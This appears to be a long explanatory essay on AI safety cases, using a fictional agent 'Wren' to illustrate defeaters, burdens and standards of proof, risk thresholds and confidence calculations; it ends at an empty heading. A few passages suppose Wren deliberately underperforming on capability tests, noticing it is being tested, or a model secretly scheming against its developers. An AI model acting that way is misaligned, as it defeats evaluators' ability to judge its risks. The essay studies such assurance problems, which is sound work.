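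In Clarissa, the software that supports the method, a reviewer can attach a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" to any part of the argument. The program then treats that claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top. Someone has to investigate, turn the doubt into a specific defeater and build a small argument for or against it. If they refute the defeater, the original argument stands, and the defeater stays on file for later reviewers who have the same worry. If the defeater is right, the developer must change the argument or the system, or openly accept the problem as a residual risk.

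A confirmed defeater normally makes a claim unsupported rather than false. Suppose the developer argues that if the tests were adequate, Wren lacks the skill, and a reviewer shows that the tests were not adequate. It would be a fallacy, called denying the antecedent, to conclude that Wren has the skill.

Defeaters can also show that the claim itself was badly chosen. In another version of the electric light example from Bloomfield and colleagues, the electrician shows that the bulb, switch and wiring all work, and a reviewer objects that this shows only that the light works now. The objection is correct, so the electrician must instead claim that the light will keep working for a stated time and add evidence about how long the bulb will last. A reviewer could make the same objection to a claim about Wren that rests on the prompts and tools available on the day of the test.

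Not every doubt has to be resolved. Bloomfield and Rushby sort those that remain by risk, meaning the likelihood of a problem multiplied by the harm it would do. A single significant doubt exceeds the acceptable level of risk, so the developer must deal with it. Minor doubts are acceptable individually but can add up, so ten might be tolerable where a hundred would not. Negligible doubts stay below the limit even together. A decision-maker learns much more from a list of accepted doubts than from a bare statement that the system is safe. Developers may still disagree about whether outside evaluators should see the refuted doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues quote Shankar, a colleague who thinks "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", and their software lets the developer show or hide the defeaters.

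The difficulty with the standard is that someone has to judge which doubts are "credible", and that person may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this. They note that the judgment may rest on hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect, so they add a separate, numerical assessment of confidence.

Developers of current AI models would find it very hard to meet the standard through testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that the usual methods, such as random testing and red-teaming, give "very low confidence" because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. Engineers can often explain why a fault could not occur in an aircraft's software, but Wren's developer can say only that the team looked for the skill and did not find it, which leaves several credible doubts open. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting such a model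 inside a larger system with parts that engineers do understand, such as a monitor that checks its behaviour, which in effect replaces an inability argument with a safeguards argument.

### Defeater Cards

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and related documentation, drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater properly, and designed a one-page card around six questions. The example below shows how a reviewer might fill one in for U, the doubt about the second team's tools.

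| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The second team's result adds little to the first, because both teams ran Wren with the same software. |
| Why? | The safety case treats the results as independent. A fault in the software would make Wren fail both times. Severity: high. |
| Who? | An outside reviewer with experience of testing AI agents. |
| When? | During the review before release. Check again whenever the software changes. |
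| Where? | All 100 tasks, but not the trial with novices, who used Wren directly. |
| How? | The second team will repeat 20 tasks with its own software. Remaining risk: the two programs may share some components. |

The "why" entry is the most useful because it requires the reviewer to state an assumption that the safety case leaves unstated. One of the cards that Gohar and colleagues present also brings out such an assumption. It concerns a drone that combines radar, cameras and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The safety argument relied on the assumption that the sensors would make up for one another's mistakes. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors makes shared errors worse, and that the drone took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. It also records that the proposed remedy is not available on every type of drone.

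Gohar and colleagues recommend the cards first for projects in which one team builds the system and another maintains it, since the maintainers cannot otherwise know why the builders dismissed a doubt. This advice fits AI models, because developers update them often. However, the cards take time to write, and the evidence for them is still thin. Gohar and colleagues offer two worked examples and a public collection of twelve more, and leave user studies to later work.

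Gohar and colleagues describe a more troubling weakness, which they call defeater hacking. A developer who wants to look thorough can fill in cards for easy doubts and leave out the hard ones. Anyone who judged a safety case by its Baconian score would reward this. Their suggested remedies include outside assessment and automatic searches of logs and records of past failures.

### Doubts nobody has listed

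The main objection to all these methods is that no list can include a doubt that nobody has thought of. Goodenough and colleagues include this objection in their keypad example. Under one of their rules, the keypad is acceptable if the developer has dealt with every identified design error. They attach to this rule the defeater "Unless not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified", which more work on the errors already identified can never remove. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar concession about any argument that works through a list of hazards. Such an argument shows that the people making it know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe, but it doesn't show that none exist. The objection is stronger for AI than for keypads, which people have used for decades.

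Goodenough and colleagues reply that this is true of every safety case. People always decide at some point that they have considered enough doubts, and listing the doubts lets others check that decision. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an argument without a list would be safer. But their only advice to developers on when to stop is to continue until further doubts no longer seem credible, and a developer could follow that advice and still miss doubts that nobody has imagined.

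Other writers respond with ways to search harder. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's phrase "unknown knowns" for things people take for granted without noticing, which a search can often uncover. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests going through a safety case claim by claim with a fixed set of prompt words, as chemical engineers do when they look for hazards in a plant. For example, applying "late" to "the developer will take the model offline" raises the question of what happens in the meantime. The paper also treats a decision-maker's vague unease as a reason to investigate, and lists questions to ask when a safety case seems suspiciously coherent, such as whether it is coherent only because its authors drew the system boundary too narrowly.

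In the paper's trial case, a fictional robotics company uses an AI coding agent and claims that it could take the agent down if something went wrong. A wider boundary brings in new doubts about that claim. One is that switching off the agent would not remove its code from robots that customers had already bought.

Standard questions also help developers find reasons for doubt. The argumentation scholar Douglas Walton catalogued about 30 common forms of argument, each with its own critical questions. An argument from expert opinion has six, including how credible the expert is as a source. Because the questions are based on other people's experience, they can raise doubts that would not have occurred to the developer. They are less useful for a new technology, where there is less experience to draw on.

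None of these searches can find a doubt that depends on a fact nobody knows yet. The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* has an entry for "unknown unknowns", which a developer can tick after acknowledging the limits of the evidence and making a plan to watch for unforeseen risks. As a defeater, the entry is hardly more useful than "Unless it doesn't work". The plan is more useful because monitoring can catch a failure whose cause nobody predicted, but it helps only if people can notice the harm and stop it in time.

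Decision-makers can at least record the gaps in their understanding. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes a register that records, for each gap, how well the decision-maker understands the matter and whether the decision depends on understanding it. An executive may not know how a test program works inside and may need only its results. But the decision about Wren depends on whether the program could make a capable model fail. If the executive does not know, someone must find out, or the executive needs a good reason to trust a person who already knows. An unlisted doubt is more likely to be in such a gap than in a part of the argument that several people can explain.

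A developer can also try to estimate how much the list is missing. The fictional record of 30 older models is useful here, because the 3 models that later passed count against the tests whether or not anyone had listed the reason beforehand. The failure rate therefore covers unlisted doubts too, provided that Wren resembles the older models.

Another way to estimate how many defeaters have been missed comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two reviewers examine the same argument separately. The first finds 12 defeaters and the second finds 10, including 6 the first had also found. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defeaters, so perhaps found half of all the defeaters, which suggests a total of 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so about 4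 are missing. DeepMind's reviewers could not have made this estimate from their first pass, because each examined a different branch.

The method assumes that every defeater is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. In practice, both reviewers will find the obvious defeaters, and reviewers with similar training will tend to miss the same obscure ones. The estimate of four is therefore probably too low, and it would be more reliable if the second reviewer came from a different field.

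## Burdens and standards of proof for a claim of safety

Two reviewers could accept the same list of defeaters, give the same probability that Wren lacks apprentice-level skill, and still disagree about whether to release it. One might think the developer must show that Wren is safe, while the other thinks a critic must show that it is dangerous. They might also disagree about how sure anyone needs to be. Courts settle the first disagreement with a burden of proof, which determines which side must establish a claim and therefore loses if it doesn't. They settle the second with a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be.

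### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence to make an issue worth considering, and the judge decides whether a party has met it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the fact-finder. *§ 4.03 Burden of Persuasion*, from a guide to North Carolina law, also calls it the "risk of nonpersuasion". The risk is that the side with this burden loses if nobody can prove anything.

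The duty to raise an issue and the burden of proof on that issue can fall on opposite sides. Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, give the example of a murder trial in California. The prosecution has to prove a killing with malice aforethought. The defendant has to raise self-defence, but once it is raised, the prosecution also has to prove that the killing was not in self-defence.

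A review of Wren could work the same way. The developer would bear the burden of persuasion throughout. A critic who suspected that Wren had held back on purpose would have to offer some evidence, such as a transcript in which Wren remarks that it is being tested. The developer would then have to show that Wren had not held back.

Nuclear licensing in the United States already follows this pattern. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, the applicant normally has the burden. A 2009 digest of NRC decisions adds that an outside objector must first produce enough evidence "to require reasonable minds to inquire further". The applicant need not keep proving facts that nobody has questioned, and an objector cannot demand newer information without giving a reason to doubt the old. In one case about Three Mile Island, an objector had disobeyed the licensing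 board's orders, so the board made it present its case first, but the burden of proof stayed with the plant's operator.

This threshold keeps critics from delaying a decision forever by listing conceivable doubts. It is harder to defend when critics can't see the evidence. Courts have sometimes questioned it where the applicant or the agency's staff held the relevant information, although the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978. An AI developer holds nearly all the relevant information, including test transcripts and training details, so reviewers should either get access to it or face a lower threshold. Safety reviews also should not adopt the courtroom rule that a party concedes any claim it fails to contest, since people outside the company may leave Wren's test log undisputed only because they haven't seen it.

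### What it means to presume a system unsafe

In law, a true presumption depends on proof of a basic fact. For example, once a party proves that it posted a letter properly, the court presumes that the letter arrived. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the other side must then produce evidence to rebut the presumption, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party that originally had it.

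The presumption of innocence is different because the accused doesn't have to prove any basic fact to benefit from it. *§ 5.09 Criminal Presumptions* explains it as the traditional way of saying that the prosecution has the burden of persuasion. "Presumed unsafe until shown otherwise" is best understood in the same way, as meaning that the developer loses if the reviewer remains unsure. It is not evidence that Wren is dangerous, so it gives the reviewer no reason to lower the probability that Wren is safe.

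*Taking control* (2023) proposes such a rule for AI. Under it, developers could not exceed a certain amount of computing power unless they gave affirmative evidence of safety. The paper objects that company policies based on tests for dangerous abilities "reverse the burden of proof", because they allow developers to continue until the risk has appeared. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set an acceptable level for each kind of risk and require developers to show that they stay below it.

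How much the burden of proof matters depends on the standard. Two failed tests with a possible shared flaw left a reviewer 85% sure that Wren lacked the skill. If the standard is 95%, this evidence leads to opposite decisions depending on who has the burden. A developer who must show that Wren lacks the skill loses, because 85% is not enough. A critic who must show that Wren has the skill also loses, having reached only 15%.

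If the standard of proof is 95%, the burden of proof determines the outcome whenever the probability that the system is safe is between 5% and 95%. If the standard is "more likely than not", the burden matters only when that probability is exactly 50%. Presuming a system unsafe is therefore a mild rule when the standard is low, but it becomes severe as the standard rises.

The burden also has to fall on a particular company. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would place it on the makers of frontier models, but says that much of it will probably continue to fall on the businesses that deploy them. These businesses may be unable to meet it alone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that a customer buys the model without the maker's controls, so a safety claim that relies on those controls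 doesn't apply to the customer's use of the model. The paper recommends that AI developers, like makers of car and railway components, supply a safety justification that states the conditions under which it holds. The maker would then bear the burden for the model, and the customer would bear it for how the model is used.

### Would a demand for proof amount to a ban?

Nobody knows how to prove that a highly capable model is safe, so critics of putting the burden of proof on developers say that, taken literally, it would ban AI development. They also worry that under a less literal version, regulators might require a filing of thousands of pages, which only large companies could afford to write, or proof of some narrow property that has little to do with safety. Anthropic once nearly accepted the critics' premise. An early version of its scaling policy, quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralised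 AGI Project* (2025), described affirmative evidence of a model's safety as "generally not possible today", and Anthropic took this to imply that it might have to pause.

Part of the objection depends on taking "proof" to mean certainty. Courts don't require certainty even to send someone to prison. Canada's Supreme Court said in 1997 that proof beyond a reasonable doubt "is not proof beyond any doubt". If developers only had to show that a model was more likely safe than not, they could release a great many models.

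The rest of the objection still holds, because a developer may be unable to meet a high standard in practice. If there is a 15% chance that all of Wren's tests share a flaw, no number of failed tests could take a reviewer who began at even odds above 87%. Under a 95% standard, the developer would have to find better tests or rely on safeguards. If the model had no adequate safeguards either, the rule would amount to a ban until someone found a better method. Supporters accept this. *Taking control* compares AI development with other dangerous experiments, which people may not run if they cannot show that the risk is acceptable. The actual disagreement between the two sides is over how high the standard should be.

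### The three legal standards

A company can accept a burden of proof without setting a standard of proof. For example, the "affirmative case" in Anthropic's former policy had to show that the company had reduced risks to "acceptable levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 10% for this part of the policy, partly because it had not explained how it would show that risks were acceptable. Neither a developer nor a critic could have told in advance whether a given case would succeed.

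American courts mainly use three standards of proof. The numbers below are suggestions collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) and its entry on legal evidence.

| Standard | Where courts use it | Suggested probability |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence, or "balance of probabilities" | Most civil cases | More than 0.5 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Weighty civil decisions, such as committing someone to hospital against their will | About 0.75 to 0.8 |
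| Proof beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal cases | About 0.9 to 0.95 |

The same evidence can meet one standard but fail another. A jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but the victim's family later won a civil case against him. At 85%, the claim about Wren's skill would meet the first two standards but fail the third.

Courts avoid stating standards of proof as numbers. Judges have explained reasonable doubt with phrases such as "moral certainty", and an American appeal court complained in 1988 that attempts to define it only "muddy the water". Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, notes that this vagueness could be defended because it lets the judge or jury apply whatever standard best suits the case. He is unconvinced by the objection that a numerical standard would make it arbitrary to convict at 0.95 and acquit at 0.94. A verbal standard also has a cut-off somewhere,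 and a number only makes it visible.

The defence of vague standards of proof assumes that the fact-finder is impartial. If the company that wants to release a model also interprets the standard, a vague standard lets the company decide what "acceptable" means after seeing the results.

### Carneades: a standard for every claim

Building a standard of proof into the argument diagram is one way to make it precise. In the Carneades software, the user gives each statement its own standard, and the program shades the statements that meet theirs. *Visualizing Carneades Argument Graphs* (Gordon, 2007) tries this on Wigmore's chart of the Umilian murder case. It applies the same standard to every statement, which passes if the best argument for it beats every argument against it.

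The claim that Jedrusik's letter to the priest was untrue failed because the arguments for and against it were equally strong. The claim that Jedrusik had falsely accused Umilian depended on it, so that claim failed too. But the claim that Umilian felt a murderous emotion still passed, because Gordon had entered two other arguments for it, that Umilian saw Jedrusik every day and that his wife stayed on at the farm.

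This result should worry anyone who uses the software on a safety case. Wigmore used those two facts to explain why Umilian's anger over the accusation would have lasted. If there was no false accusation, they give little reason to think he was angry at all. Gordon drew them as independent support, and the software could not detect the mistake. A developer could make the same mistake by entering "the testers were skilled" as a separate argument that Wren lacks the skill, when it only strengthens the argument from the test scores.

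Gordon and Walton later defined the legal standards for the model. An "audience", such as a jury, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. The standards then build on one another:

- Preponderance: the strongest argument for the claim outweighs the strongest argument against it.
- Clear and convincing: the strongest argument for the claim also exceeds a set weight, and it wins by at least a set margin.
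- Beyond a reasonable doubt: in addition, the strongest argument against the claim falls below a set weight.

Suppose reviewers give a weight of 0.8 to the argument that Wren lacks the skill because it failed the tests. They give 0.3 to the best opposing argument, which is that a similar model from the same developer has the skill. Suppose also that clear and convincing evidence requires a weight above 0.7 and a margin above 0.4 over the opposing argument, and that reasonable doubt begins when the opposing argument reaches 0.2. The claim is then clear and convincing, with a weight of 0.8 and a margin of 0.5. It isn't proved beyond a reasonable doubt, because the opposing argument has a weight of 0.3. To meet that standard, the developer has to answer the argument about the similar model, since more tests of the same kind would only add weight to the first argument.

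The model also assigns the burden of production. Whoever makes an argument must support its ordinary premises, and the other side must support any exception. If the reviewers accept the exception that the test software was faulty, the argument from the tests no longer counts at all.

Carneades compares only the strongest arguments on each side and does not add up their weights, because Gordon and Walton think nobody can assume that arguments are independent. The developer therefore gets no extra credit for ten tests that share a flaw. A second test by a separate team with its own software would be new evidence, but it also gets no extra credit unless someone combines the two tests into one stronger argument.

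Gordon and Walton think standards of proof should not be read as probabilities. They leave the thresholds to the rules of each proceeding, so the software can show whether Wren meets a given standard, but not which standard to use.

### Deriving the standard from the costs of error

In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed that a court should convict only when the expected harm of convicting is lower than that of acquitting. Each expected harm is the harm of the possible mistake, convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one, multiplied by the probability of that mistake.

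The same reasoning applies to a decision about deployment. Let P be the probability that the system is safe.

expected cost of deploying = (1 − P) × cost of deploying an unsafe system

expected cost of withholding = P × cost of withholding a safe system

Deploying is better when the first is smaller than the second, which is to say when the odds of safety, P ÷ (1 − P), exceed the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of withholding a safe one. Solving for P gives the rule:

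deploy only if P > 1 ÷ (1 + cost of withholding a safe system ÷ cost of deploying an unsafe one)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Deploying an unsafe system is this many times as costly as withholding a safe one | P must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 19 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 |

A developer who adopts the criminal courts' 0.95 threshold therefore assumes that releasing an unsafe model would be 19 times as bad as withholding a safe one. This might be reasonable if the worst Wren could do was help a few novices break into small businesses. The threshold is far too lax if the model could cause a catastrophe. If withholding a safe model would cost society $1 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the ratio is 10,000 to 1, and a 5% chance of disaster is about 500 times too high.

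The formula doesn't always favour caution. People often criticize drug regulators for keeping useful medicines from patients, and withholding a model that would speed up medical research could also lead to deaths. *Burden of proof*, an article on how strict legal standards should be, describes strictness as a trade-off between wrongly holding people liable and wrongly letting them off. A stricter standard for AI would likewise mean fewer unsafe releases and more safe models withheld. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest expected mistakes, so the argument for a higher one has to be that releasing an unsafe model is much worse than withholding a safe one.

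Another legal scholar, Lillquist, objected that Kaplan had counted the losses from wrong decisions but not the benefits of right ones. To correct this, the loss from deploying an unsafe system should be the difference between the outcome if the developer deploys it and the outcome if the developer withholds it. The loss from withholding a safe system should be calculated in the same way.

This correction creates a loophole for AI developers. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a developer could argue that withholding its own would prevent little harm, so the threshold should be low. If the rival reasons the same way, both release, and each is partly responsible for the danger that the other used as an excuse. A regulator with authority over both companies could avoid this problem by comparing a world in which both release with a world in which neither does. This is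 a good reason to have someone other than the developer decide how much harm to count against deployment.

High thresholds are also hard to check in practice. If a reviewer's probabilities were accurate, at most about one in 10,000 of the systems they approved under a 0.9999 standard would be unsafe. Developers release far too few major models for anyone to test this. Long arguments make the standard even harder to meet. The seven-part fragment in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* would need about 99.9986% confidence in each part to reach 99.99% overall.

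### Risk and confidence in the estimate of risk

Kaplan's formula treats a system as either safe or unsafe. Many safety cases claim that the chance of a disaster is below some target, and a reader can doubt whether that claim is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses a weather forecast to explain the difference between confidence in a claim and a probability stated within it. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and past predictions of sun have been right 95% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is and would apply to every such prediction. A forecast can also state a probability, such as a 10% chance of rain, and the forecaster may be wrong about that too.

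Suppose a developer sets a target of at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and is 95% sure that the model's risk is exactly at the target. The other 5% covers the possibility that the developer has misunderstood something important. In that case, the risk might be as high as 1 in 10. The expected risk is:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0051, or about 0.5%

The expected risk is about fifty times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong. The developer could still truthfully report that the model met the target with a confidence that would satisfy most criminal courts, and a decision-maker might reasonably conclude that the risk was about 1 in 10,000.

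Reducing the main estimate would hardly help, because the expected risk would still be 0.5% even if that estimate fell to zero. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% would reduce the expected risk to about 0.02%, which is twice the target. To get below the target, the developer would need to do both, for example with a main estimate of 1 in 100,000 and slightly more than 99.9% confidence.

The figure of 1 in 10 is the weak point in this calculation, because it describes a situation that the developer has by definition failed to understand. If the risk in that situation were 1 in 100, the expected risk would be about 0.06%, or six times the target. But leaving the figure out means assuming that the risk stays at the target even when the safety case is wrong. A safety case should therefore report the estimated risk, the confidence in that estimate and a guess at how high the risk could be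 if the estimate is wrong.

The calculation also helps a developer compare two strategies. The developer can make a strong claim, such as "this model poses no cyber risk", in which readers will have little confidence, or claim only that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more than some figure, which is easier to support. The strategy with the lower expected risk is better, and it may be the one with the more modest claim.

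### Targets for AI and for other industries

A target is meaningful only if it specifies a harm and a period, and people often omit one or both when they apply a figure from one industry to another. Wasil and colleagues report that the NRC limits the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1%, and explain in a footnote that this means 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. If a resident's yearly risk of dying in other accidents were 1 in 2,000, the limit would be 1 in 2 million. *Taking control* treats a 0.1% limit on added cancer risk as a plain probability of 1 in 1,000, which would be a much weaker requirement.

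Some people who work on AI safety want companies to make "high-assurance" safety cases once AI becomes very powerful. One suggested limit is a 0.25% chance of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, over an AI company's lifetime. The argument for accepting any risk is similar to Kaplan's. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, and delaying AI that could save lives also does harm. Ideally the whole industry would share a single 0.25% limit, since ten companies with separate limits could together impose a risk of about 2.5%.

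| Source of the target | Harm | Limit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear regulation | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 | Per year |
| International Electrotechnical Commission, "incredible" band | Failure of an electronic safety system | 1 in 10 million | Per year |
| Buhl and colleagues' sketch | Event that kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 10 million | Per year |
| Wasil and colleagues' illustration | Widespread loss of control of AI | 1 in 100,000 | Not stated |
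| High-assurance proposal | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 400 | Lifetime of a company |

A reactor that just met the limit for core damage would have about a 0.4% chance of such damage over 40 years. This can't be compared directly with the 0.25% lifetime budget for AI, because a damaged core might kill nobody, while an existential catastrophe would affect everyone. The AI limit allows far more harm than any other limit in the table. Even so, the developer in the earlier example, with its expected risk of 0.5%, would use up twice the lifetime budget with a single model.

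Even this permissive limit may be too hard to meet. Suppose all the evidence about a powerful model was favorable, but reviewers still saw a 3% chance that it was secretly scheming against its developers. If a scheming model would certainly cause a catastrophe, the company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12 to 1 to reduce the risk from 3% to 0.25%. The pessimistic view is that no known method can reliably supply such evidence, so companies that build AI better than top human experts within a few years have less than a 20% chance of making an adequate safety case, and competition will push them to proceed without one. A limit of 1% or 5% would be easier to meet but would allow much more danger. A company that intends to proceed anyway might do better to publish a frank estimate of the risk.

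### Fixed or flexible standards

If the standard depends on the consequences of error, it should apparently change from case to case. A murder trial would need stronger proof than a shoplifting trial, and a model that might help cause a pandemic would need stronger proof of safety than Wren. But officially, the law applies the same standard to all criminal cases, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear whether judges and juries follow it strictly.

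One argument for fixed standards draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a wrongful conviction does a special moral harm and that people accused of crimes are entitled to have the state weigh that harm consistently. A varying standard would expose some of them to a greater risk of it than others. The argument is much weaker for AI, because refusing to let a company release a model does not condemn anyone. If anyone has a claim to equal treatment here, it is the public, and a fixed standard of 95% would expose people to far more expected harm from dangerous models than from harmless ones.

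The philosopher Federico Picinali raises a different objection, which is that fact-finding is about what to believe, and the consequences of a mistake are reasons for acting, not for believing that someone is guilty. One reply is to consider the consequences only when choosing the threshold, and the evidence only when deciding whether the case meets it. Developers would do well to follow this rule. The people who estimate the probability that Wren has a dangerous skill should not consider how much a delay would cost the company.

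A 1975 nuclear licensing decision in the NRC digest says that how far an applicant must persuade the licensing board should depend on the gravity of the matter in dispute. The proposals for AI would similarly set stricter limits for graver risks. Wasil and colleagues suggest, only as illustrations, a maximum probability of 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock and 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that the project's board set a limit for each kind of risk, perhaps a stricter one for an irreversible loss of control than for a concentration of power.

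Standards of proof can vary between kinds of harm and still be fixed in advance for each kind. Predictability matters more in AI than the arguments about criminal trials suggest, because the developer usually runs the tests and often makes the final decision. A developer who could set the standard after testing would be tempted to choose one its model had already met.

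## Judging the case as a whole

A standard of proof can apply to each part of a case or to the case as a whole, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. Given the evidence, the probability of carelessness is 0.6 and the probability of causation is 0.7. If the standard applies to each part, the plaintiff wins, because both are more likely than not. But if the two are independent, meaning that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other, the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the plaintiff has won with a claim that is probably false. This is the conjunction paradox, which L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who revived Bacon's idea of probability, set out in 1977.

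The obvious remedy is to apply the standard to the whole claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Brian Leiter object that this makes a charge harder to prove if the law happens to define it with more elements. Murder has roughly two elements and theft has four. To make the whole charge 95% probable, a prosecutor would have to prove each element to about 97.5% for murder, but to about 98.7% for theft.

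Another legal scholar, Edward Cheng, would compare the plaintiff's account with each alternative separately. In the negligence example, the plaintiff's account has a probability of 0.42. The alternatives are causation without carelessness (0.28), carelessness without causation (0.18) and neither (0.12). The plaintiff's account is more probable than any one alternative, so on Cheng's approach the plaintiff wins. Rafal Urbaniak replies that the three alternatives have a combined probability of 0.58, and the defendant should win if any of them is true.

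Urbaniak's reply is decisive for a safety case, because the public is harmed whichever necessary subclaim turns out to be false. The objection about theft and murder matters much less here, because nobody is entitled to have a complicated system approved as easily as a simple one. The standard should therefore apply to the top claim.

### Twenty subclaims at 95%

Suppose a top claim depends on twenty subclaims all being true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A safety case could therefore meet the criminal courts' standard of proof for every subclaim and still probably fail to support its top claim.

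If the reviewer doesn't know how the subclaims depend on one another, the probability that all twenty are true could be anything from 0 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if the subclaims are either all true or all false. It is 0 if in every possible case exactly one of them is false, which can happen because twenty 5% chances add up to 100%. To be at least 95% sure of the top claim whatever the dependence, the reviewer would need to be 99.75% sure of each subclaim.

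The subclaims of a safety case probably tend to be true or false together, because the same people did the work with the same methods. This makes the top claim more probable than the product of the subclaims' probabilities, but the reviewer needs a model of the dependence to say by how much. A flaw shared by several tests of one claim has the opposite effect, because the tests then provide less evidence than they seem to.

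### What a Bayesian network adds

A Bayesian network has a table of probabilities for each box, as well as arrows between the boxes. The case of Sally Clark shows why the arrows matter. A British jury convicted her of murdering her two infant sons, who died in 1996 and 1998. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of a sudden natural death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and multiplied this figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. Multiplying the figures assumes that the deaths were independent, but a family's genes or surroundings might put both children at risk.

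Norman Fenton and Martin Neil later built a network for the case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. The network has an arrow from the cause of the first death to the cause of the second, and arrows from each cause to the medical signs. Fenton and Neil then added the prosecution's evidence one item at a time.

| Evidence so far | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9% |
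| Bruising on the first son | 28.9% |
| No sign of disease in the first son | 30.9% |
| Bruising on the second son | 69.1% |
| No sign of disease in the second son | 70.2% |

New evidence then emerged that the first son had a disease. Adding this evidence alone lowers the probability of guilt to about 0.5%, because the disease makes a natural death more likely for the first son and, through the arrow between the two causes of death, for the second son too. An appeal court overturned Clark's conviction.

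The numbers are hard to find. A box needs a probability for every combination of states of the boxes that point to it, so a box with three yes-or-no boxes pointing to it needs eight probabilities. The network also needs starting probabilities, such as the 7.9%, which nobody can get from the evidence in the case.

The same difficulty arises with the twenty subclaims. Suppose they depend on one common cause, whether the developer's methods were sound. The reviewer then needs three numbers: the probability that the methods were sound, and the probability of a subclaim if they were and if they weren't. Here are two invented sets of these numbers, with the case where the subclaims are independent for comparison.

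| Chance the methods were sound | Subclaim true if sound | Subclaim true if unsound | Each subclaim overall | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Independence assumed | | | 0.95 | 0.36 |

Each subclaim is 95% probable in all three rows, yet the probability of the top claim varies widely. A reviewer who has no record of how often such methods fail can't choose between 78% and 60%, and would do better to try a range of values and report how much the result changes. If the standard is 95%, the safety case fails in every row, so the reviewer can reject it without deciding which row is right.

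### NASA's review of the methods

Engineers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, and most of the others used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, which keeps ignorance separate from disbelief. Where they could, they took a worked example from the original proposal, changed some of the inputs and checked whether the result still made sense. They found an implausible result for nine of the twelve.

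One method used a Bayesian network to calculate confidence that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated hazards A and B. One input was confidence that the engineers had identified all the hazards. With that input at 99.9%, the method gave 90.0% confidence in the system's safety. With the input at 0.1%, which means near certainty that the engineers had missed a hazard, it still gave 86.4%.

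Another method's result depended on how engineers counted the hazards. The argument covered 21 hazards, and Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one of them nearly worthless. Support for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. They then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, and support fell to 0.08, which the method rated unacceptable. Such a method lets good evidence about some hazards make up for bad evidence about another, but a single uncontrolled hazard can cause an accident.

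The evidence for the methods was weak. Researchers tested one method by comparing its results with 31 master's students' judgments of sample arguments. The results differed from the students' judgments by about as much as each student's judgments varied when repeated, but the researchers had used the same data to set up the method. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, which is evidence only of their opinion.

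These counterexamples don't prove that the methods usually fail. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method could go wrong in extreme cases and still be accurate in most, but they hold that its inventors must show that it is. A good test would compare calculated confidence with later accidents across many real systems. Accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential, so nobody has the records to do it.

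### A panel of language models

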